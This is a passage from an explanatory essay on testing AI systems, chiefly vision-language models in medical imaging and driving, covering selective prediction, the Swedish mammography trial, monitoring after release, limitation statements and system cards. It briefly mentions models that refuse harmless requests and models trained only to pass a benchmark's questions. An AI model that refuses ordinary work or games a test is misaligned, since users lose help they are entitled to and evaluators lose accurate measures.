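By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, close to the 275 million in RAND's test. This does not pass the test, which also requires that nobody died and that the same system drove every mile, because Waymo's total measures only distance. The cars were also already driving themselves in real traffic when they covered this distance, which fits Kalra and Paddock's conclusion that test drives alone cannot prove a car's safety before its release. They call for other methods, and for rules that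 can change as evidence comes in. Closed-loop simulation is one such method, but its results are only as good as the simulator.

### Letting the system decline

A system doesn't have to answer every case. In selective prediction, it answers when it is confident enough and passes the rest to a person. Two figures describe the result:

coverage = cases answered ÷ all cases

selective risk = wrong answers ÷ cases answered

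Suppose a hospital has 1,000 scans, and radiologists who read all of them would make 40 errors. Most of those errors would be on the hard scans, which the AI is likely to decline. The table uses invented numbers to compare four ways of dividing the work.

| Who reads what | AI answers | AI errors | Selective risk | Radiologists read | Radiologists' errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
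| The AI reads everything | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| The AI declines 300 | 700 | 21 | 3% | 300 | 30 | 51 |
| The AI declines 600 | 400 | 4 | 1% | 600 | 37 | 41 |
| Radiologists read everything | 0 | 0 | – | 1,000 | 40 | 40 |

When the AI declines 300 scans, its selective risk falls from 10% to 3%. At three minutes per scan, radiologists then spend 15 hours on work they would avoid if the AI answered everything. Together, the AI and radiologists make 51 errors, whereas radiologists alone would make 40. The AI's 3% error rate is lower than the radiologists' overall rate of 4%, but the AI answers the easier scans, on which radiologists would have made only 10 errors. The stricter rule nearly eliminates the extra errors and still saves radiologists from reading 400 scans, or 20 hours of work.

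Selective risk means little without coverage, since a model could bring its risk close to zero by answering only a few obvious cases. The approach also works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. If its confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, declining 300 scans would leave the selective risk at 10%.

A good test therefore has to measure needless abstention too, as Nguyen and colleagues do in their driving benchmark. There is a related trade-off in Desai and colleagues' data, where models that are better at refusing harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones.

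The confidence threshold needs testing at each site. As the London results showed, a threshold that suits one set of scans can be badly wrong for another. If the AI suddenly declined twice as many scans, a hospital that had reduced its staff could not read them all in time.

### Trials in the real workflow

Researchers can use past scans to estimate how an AI would change a hospital's work. Kelly and colleagues calculated that using Google's AI as the second of two readers would cut total reading time by 32% and find 18% more cancers. This arrangement would also send 60% more scans to the panel that settles doubtful cases. Unlike a trial, the calculation cannot show whether the panel would accept the AI's correct alarms, because the human decisions in it came from old records.

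The Swedish mammography trial provides some of the strongest evidence for any medical imaging AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score. According to Lund University, one radiologist read the mammograms with lower scores, two read those with high scores, and the AI marked suspicious spots for them.

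Random assignment makes it very unlikely that differences between the women explain the result. The radiologists used the AI in their daily work, so the result reflects the effects of any automation bias and any good advice they rejected. The researchers also followed the women for two years, which revealed many of the cancers that both the AI and the radiologists had missed. A comparison with the radiologists' own readings would not have counted those cancers.

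The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which come to light between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a reduction of 12%. The uncertainty ranged from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the trial does not prove that AI prevents interval cancers. The researchers had set out to show that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and they narrowly succeeded. Even with more than 100,000 women in the trial, each group had only about 80 to 90 interval cancers.

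The rise in cancers found at screening, described earlier, came without a higher rate of false alarms. In both groups, 98.5% of the women without cancer were correctly told they were clear. The trial did not measure whether fewer women died of breast cancer.

A trial can also include a safety check before it ends. Sánchez describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it. The difference was not quite statistically significant, but the analysis was meant to check that detection had not fallen.

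The Swedish trial tested Transpara, a dedicated detector, not a VLM. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes Transpara as a convolutional neural network. This is an older type of image-analysis network, and Transpara's task in the trial was much narrower than drafting a report. The trial is therefore an example of how to test a VLM, but it is not evidence that a VLM would pass.

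### Monitoring after release

Some changes happen only after a hospital starts using a system. The hospital may buy a new scanner, serve different patients or receive a software update. Staff can notice some effects quickly. In London, they saw within two weeks that the AI was calling back too many women.

A rise in missed cancers is much harder to notice. The London test lasted about six weeks and included 73 cancers found at screening, or about 12 a week. If the AI began to catch 80% of such cancers instead of 90%, it would miss roughly one more each week. Kelly and colleagues found that the scans and the results of both AI and human readers varied widely from week to week, which could easily hide such a change.

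If no person reads the scans that the AI clears, a missed cancer may go undiscovered for years. A hospital could have radiologists check a random sample of these scans. In the earlier example, where 1% of patients were ill, about one in 900 cleared patients had the disease, so checking 1,000 cleared scans would find roughly one missed case. Hospitals can get earlier warnings by tracking how often the AI raises an alarm or declines to answer, and by rerunning a fixed set of old scans after each update.

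Outsiders can do part of the monitoring of driverless cars because companies must report crashes to the US government. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, used these reports to study crashes from 2021 to 2024. Human drivers often do not report minor crashes, so a fair comparison between human drivers and driverless cars has to exclude them. The researchers judged that only 22% of the 736 reported crashes with the automation switched on were serious enough for a police report (IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*).

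Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars were in 64 such crashes, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. In Austin, however, they crashed at a higher rate than human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). The Austin figure may rest on very few crashes, since the 64 were spread across four cities, but it is still a good reason to publish results for each city as well as the average. IIHS could not calculate rates for the other companies because only Waymo's mileage was available.

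### Official guidance in 2025 and 2026

The US FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI medical devices covers several of these steps. It recommends that companies test devices on data independent of the training data, report results for relevant groups of patients, and plan how they will monitor performance after release.

The FDA also has guidance on products that change, which it updated in August 2025. A company can submit a plan that lists the changes it intends to make and the tests that each new version must pass. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can release versions that follow it without applying again.

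The August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI puts benchmark tests before clinical ones, the same order used here. None of these documents sets a general pass mark for VLMs or covers chatbots whose makers do not offer them for diagnosis.

### Slow tests, new versions and training for the test

One objection is that good tests take too long. The Swedish trial began enrolling women in April 2021, and its final results came out in January 2026. Over a similar period, VLMs went from rarities to everyday products. Waiting can also harm patients who can't get a scan read in time.

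But most of the sequence is much faster. A text-only baseline takes little more than rerunning the same questions without the images, and the silent test in London exposed a serious problem within two weeks. The slowest part of the Swedish trial was the two-year wait for interval cancers. A trial of software that moves collapsed lungs to the front of the queue could be far shorter, because the outcome is clear within days.

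A stronger objection is that the product changes while the trial is running. The Swedish researchers used version 1.7 of Transpara. By the time they published their final results, version 2.1 had been available to clinics for about a year. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran both versions on 117,709 mammograms from Norway.

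The new version gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the share hardly changed, from 45.0% to 44.5%, because 23 of the 200 cancers moved up to the highest score and 24 moved down from it. The new version also gave that score to 31.4% of the healthy women whom radiologists had called back unnecessarily, up from 25.2%.

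The Swedish result probably still holds for the new version, but a hospital should not assume that it does. A comparison on stored scans can show whether an update detects at least as many cancers, but not whether radiologists would respond to the new marks in the same way. A sensible compromise would be to repeat the stored-scan and silent tests for every update, and the full trial only when the use or the workflow changes. The hospital would also need a supplier that announces updates and lets it keep the old version until the tests are done. A provider of a general-purpose VLM may not offer that.

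Finally, developers can train a model to pass a stress test. The training that greatly improved Gemma's results on DriveAnswer may have taught it only what that benchmark's incomplete questions look like. A tester could check by leaving one of DriveAnswer's seven question types out of the training and then testing the model on it, or by withholding evidence in a way the developer has never seen. If the model still declines to answer when it lacks the necessary evidence, the improvement extends beyond the kinds of questions it was trained on.

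## What should developers report about limitations?

Few hospitals or carmakers can run every test, so they depend on what the developer tells them. A developer can publish an accurate score and still mislead a buyer by leaving out how the model got it. A useful limitation statement lists the ability tested, the input format and test harness, the text-only baseline, the known failures and their rates, the untested populations and conditions, and the uses the evidence does not support.

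### Making a vague claim precise

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it called the model "the new state-of-the-art model for tasks involving vision" and said it could extract precise numbers from detailed scientific figures. Roboflow ran the model on 67 visual tasks, including counting objects and finding defects, and disputes the state-of-the-art claim in *Claude Fable 5 for Vision* (2026). Roboflow sells computer vision software, so it isn't a neutral judge. But "tasks involving vision" is so broad that almost any test could count for or against the claim.

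Figures that Anthropic published later allow a more precise version. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 includes results for Fable 5 on Chartography, a set of 100 tasks on specialised charts such as survival curves and wind roses. Using those results, a limitation statement for Fable 5 could look like this:

| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Ability tested | Answering questions about specialised charts, within a range that experts set for each chart |
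| Input and harness | Charts as images, maximum reasoning effort, with or without tools for cropping images and running code |
| Result | 84.2% with the tools, 36.6% without them (average of five runs) |
| Text-only baseline | To be added: accuracy on the same questions without the charts |
| Known failures | Wrong on about one task in six with the tools and nearly two in three without them. To be added: rates for each type of chart |
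| Not covered by this test | Medical scans, photographs, road scenes |
| Unsupported uses | Diagnosing from scans, driving, and reading charts unchecked where an error could cause harm |

A reader of the original claim would not know about the 48-point gap between the two results. A company that built Fable 5 into a product without the tools would get less than half the accuracy. The entries still to be added are also useful, because buyers can see from them what to ask for.

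A warning that "the model can make mistakes" is true of every model, so it doesn't help anyone choose between them. Performance rates do help if the developer picks ones that carry over to other users. For a medical product, these are sensitivity and specificity rather than the share of alarms that are correct.

### Cards, guidelines and labels

**Model cards** are short documents that describe a model's intended uses, test results and limitations. System cards are usually longer and also cover the safeguards around the model. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) describes model cards as providing "essential information", including known limitations. Developers largely choose which tests of image understanding to include.

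Developers also choose when to publish their models' limitations. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google promised to disclose its models' limitations and inappropriate uses. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card. A spokesperson said on 2 April that one was "forthcoming", but it was still missing a week later, according to Fortune (2025). Google published it on 16 April, about three weeks after the release.

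Google DeepMind (2026) describes Gemini Robotics ER 2 as a model that specialises in visual and spatial reasoning for robots, but its model card refers readers to the card for Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, for known limitations. People building robots also need to know how often the robotics model itself misjudges a distance or wrongly reports that a task is finished.

**TRIPOD-LLM and STARD-AI** are checklists for researchers who publish medical studies. TRIPOD-LLM, from January 2025, covers studies of language models in health care. It has 19 main items and 50 sub-items, and the sub-items that apply depend on the type of study. STARD-AI, from September 2025, covers studies of how accurately an AI system diagnoses. It adds 18 new or modified items to an older checklist, including items on the data, the AI system and possible bias. A study of a VLM that reads X-rays may need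 both. A completed checklist helps readers recognise a weak study without making the study stronger.

US law requires manufacturers of medical devices, but not developers of general-purpose chatbots, to provide labelling that explains what the product is for and how to use it safely, with relevant warnings. In its January 2025 draft guidance, the FDA suggests including a model card in the labelling of AI devices.

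Once its postponed duties apply, the EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to supply instructions for use. These must state the system's purpose, its accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, and the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also cover performance for particular groups of people and the kind of input the system needs. These requirements are close to the list at the start of this section, although the Act does not mention a text-only baseline.

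### What two system cards report about images

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published system cards for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, two days apart. The cards' sections on images cover different questions.

Anthropic reports how accurately its model Fable 5.1 works with charts, engineering drawings, PDF documents and a computer screen. Tools nearly doubled the model's score for turning pictures of machine parts into design programs, from 0.437 to 0.843 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. They made almost no difference on questions about professional documents (85.4% without and 85.1% with), so a buyer can't assume that tools will help with every visual task.

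The scoring rule also affects how capable a model appears. When Fable 5.1 operated a computer from screenshots, it earned 77.9% of the available partial credit but completed 41.7% of the tasks in full. The partial-credit score is more useful to a researcher measuring progress, while a company that needs finished work would learn more from the completion rate.

Anthropic is also open about the effect of the input format. In its own test on US Treasury documents, it gave the model extracted text. Anthropic notes that Fable 5 scored only 57.9% on the harder questions when Databricks, the benchmark's developer, supplied the documents as images. Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, scored 67.1% in Anthropic's test with text. Other differences between the two set-ups may explain part of the gap.

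The section on images doesn't include scores with the images removed, so readers can't tell how many answers the model could have guessed without them. The two health benchmarks consist of written conversations, so good results on them are no evidence that Fable 5.1 can read a scan.

The "Vision" section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often the model responded safely to forbidden requests that combined text and images. Astra generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol. This result is useful, but a hospital could not learn from this section how often Astra misreads images.

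OpenAI's warnings about its other tests are good examples of limitation statements. The company explains that error rates on deliberately difficult conversations do not represent normal use. Astra never attacked a forbidden target in one test, but OpenAI warns that this result does not establish how the model would behave elsewhere. A perfect score on a set of X-rays would merit the same kind of warning.

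Both companies also report scores on HealthBench Professional, a set of written conversations with clinicians. These scores show how much one reporting choice can matter.

| Model | Original score | Score adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 74.2 | 62.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.2 | 64.7 |

Claude leads on the original score and Astra on the adjusted one. Long answers have more chances to mention something the graders reward, so the adjustment deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. From the deduction, Claude's average answer was about

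2,000 + 500 × (74.2 − 62.1) ÷ 1.47 ≈ 6,100 characters

long, compared with 3,185 for Astra. Each company ran its own test, so neither gap proves that one model is better. But a company that published only the more flattering column could claim first place without stating anything false.

### How complete are the reports?

*A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) found large gaps in the FDA's public summaries for 692 devices. Only 3.6% of the summaries reported the race or ethnicity of the people in the tests, 81.6% did not give their ages, and fewer than half contained detailed performance results. The FDA may have seen more than it published, but hospitals can't use information that is kept confidential.

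Journals have had similar trouble with an earlier version of TRIPOD. Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2022) checked 152 studies of medical prediction models that used machine learning and found that a typical study reported only 38.7% of the items it should have. The studies were from 2018 and 2019, before TRIPOD-LLM existed, so newer ones may do better, but the result shows that publishing a checklist isn't enough to make researchers follow it.

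Liang and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models. Developers filled in the section on training most often and the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least often.

Outside auditors can also score each of a developer's disclosures. In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, for example, Google gets no point on the item about which of its products supply user data for training. These scores measure whether information is public, not whether it is correct or useful. A developer could get full marks for disclosing a benchmark result that is weak evidence of how well its model does the real task.

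### The disappearing medical disclaimers

Patients who upload a scan to a chatbot are unlikely to read a system card first. They may learn about the model's limitations only from a disclaimer in the answer, such as a reminder that it is not a doctor. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found that the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025 for written medical questions, and from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025 for mammograms, chest X-rays and skin images.

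Researchers led by Roxana Daneshjou at Stanford worry that people will overestimate how reliable chatbots' answers are (Morton, in *AI chatbots aren't giving patients safety warnings for imaging exams*). They recommend mandatory disclaimers adapted to the severity of the case.

Other studies found far more disclaimers:

- In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, ten models answered questions about low back pain. They included a disclaimer in 82.8% of answers to written questions, but in only 28% of answers about images. For ChatGPT 5 Plus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Grok 4 Expert, the share for images was zero.
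- In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, which used hip X-rays of children with cerebral palsy, the older GPT-4o included one in 96.9% of its answers, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 76.8% and Claude in 60.0%.
- *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* found a disclaimer or a referral in 99% of answers. This definition is broader, since advice to see a doctor also counts.

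These studies differ in their definitions, questions and models, so the fall to about 1% may not hold for every way of using a chatbot. The back pain study supports the concern about images, though it has only 50 image answers. The pattern is worrying because these models tend to be less reliable with images than with text.

More disclaimers would not necessarily help people spot wrong answers. In *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies*, researchers asked the two models about ten fictional eye emergencies. DeepSeek's disclaimers were hardly more common in the cases where its answers were more often harmful. A patient would have been wrong to take a missing disclaimer as a sign of safety. Putting a disclaimer on every answer would prevent that mistake, but the patient still wouldn't know which answers to distrust.

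### Do people act on stated limitations?

Wording can affect what people do with an answer. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, as in the paper's title, people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. An impersonal version ("It's not clear, but...") had a weaker effect that could be due to chance.

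The doubt in this experiment appeared right next to the answer. Readers see a limitation in a 200-page system card at a different time, if they see it at all, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about such documents.

Experience with a model can also change how much people rely on its published accuracy. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019), Yin and colleagues found that people trusted a model more when its stated accuracy was higher, but that the effect depended on the accuracy they then observed. A radiologist who has seen a hundred good drafts may therefore give little weight to an error rate in the manual. Reminders during use might work better, but *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* called for long-term studies of how people's reactions to warnings change, since people may learn to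 ignore them.

### Names and advertising for driver assistance

People who never read a product's manual still see its name. In 2019, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety asked more than 2,000 drivers about five driver-assistance systems, giving them only the names. For Tesla's "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with at most 33% for each of the other names. Some drivers may have recognised Tesla's system and judged it by its reputation, so the name may not explain the whole difference.

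California has acted against such names. Since 2023, state law has banned manufacturers and dealers from naming or describing driver assistance in a way that would make a reasonable person think the car drives itself. In a separate case that began in 2022, the state's motor vehicle department accused Tesla of misleading customers with the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". An administrative judge agreed in December 2025 and proposed suspending Tesla's licences for 30 days, but the department first gave the company time to correct its marketing. Tesla, which had already added "(Supervised)" to "Full Self-Driving", stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and avoided the suspension.

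China went further in April 2025, a few weeks after three people died in a crash involving a Xiaomi car whose driver-assistance system had been on shortly before the impact. The industry ministry told carmakers not to use terms such as "autonomous driving" or "smart driving" in advertisements for driver assistance, and to call it "combined driver assistance" instead.

These rules apply whether or not a car contains a VLM. They can stop a company from giving a car a name that overstates what it can do, but a car with an accurate name can still have an unknown error rate. No comparable rule in either place stops a developer from advertising a general chatbot's "visual reasoning".

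### The danger of understating what models can do

Critics can also mislead people by presenting a model as weaker than it is. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) gives an example from reading comprehension. In 2017, researchers added distracting sentences to the passages in a test, and a leading system's score dropped from 81 to 39. By 2019, a newer model scored 69 on the same altered passages, yet later papers still cited the 2017 result as if it described current systems.

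Delays in research make it easy to compare the successes of new models with the failures of old ones, even for someone who reads the latest literature. Bowman looked at ten papers from a 2021 conference, all analysing language models, and none covered a model released after summer 2019.

The choice of test items can also make a model look worse than it is. Anyone can build a test on which a model scores zero by collecting only questions it gets wrong, so Bowman considers absolute scores on such tests meaningless as measures of ability. B-Clean has a milder form of this problem, so developers should not report GPT-5.1's low score on the cleaned microscopy questions as evidence that it misreads 85% of microscope images.

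Bowman wrote about language models, but his two main reasons for concern also apply to VLMs. One is that researchers lose credibility when they understate what a model can do. A doctor who has seen a model correctly read scan after scan will stop trusting a researcher who insists that it "can't really see," and may then also ignore the researcher's accurate warning about the cases in which it fails.

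The other reason is preparation. Bowman expects better language technology to transform medicine, law and education, and he takes seriously the possibility that more capable AI could cause catastrophic harm. People who believe that today's models can do very little will see no need to prepare for either. The same can happen on a smaller scale with medical scans. RadLE scores rose so quickly that a hospital that had dismissed chatbots after the first results could soon have found patients arriving with much better chatbot readings than it expected.

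Overstating a medical model's abilities can kill someone, but understating them can also do harm if it keeps a useful system from patients who have no radiologist. Bowman asks researchers to apply the same standards of evidence to negative claims as to positive ones. He does not excuse hype, which he thinks is probably worst in company publicity and the media.

He proposes that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much less capable than the best current models, and whether the test was set up to trick it or a similar model. For VLMs, the report should also give the exact version, the date of the test and the harness, and state whether anyone has repeated the test on the current version. An entry for one of the brain scan results could read:

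*GPT-5.4, tested in 2026 on T1 scans from 90 patients: the diagnosis changed for 5.6% of them when the slices were in reverse order. The researchers reversed the slices to look for instability. More capable models are now available. Current version: not yet retested.*

Developers need to keep their reports of limitations up to date. Bowman points out that they tend to retest a model's successes with each new generation, but not its failures. They could rerun the tests for known failures at every release and publish the new failure rate beside the old one.

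Leading developers already date other changes to their documents. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page gives a publication or update date for each card. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a dated entry corrects a score on the visual benchmark MMMU-Pro from 70.7% to 70.6%. OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench results 19 days after publishing the card, because it had set up the test incorrectly.

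If an old version of a model failed a test, no one can be sure whether the new version has the same weakness until someone repeats the test on it. A hospital about to use the new version should plan for the failure to recur, because a mistake could harm a patient. Someone forecasting what models will soon be able to do should not assume that the failure will last.
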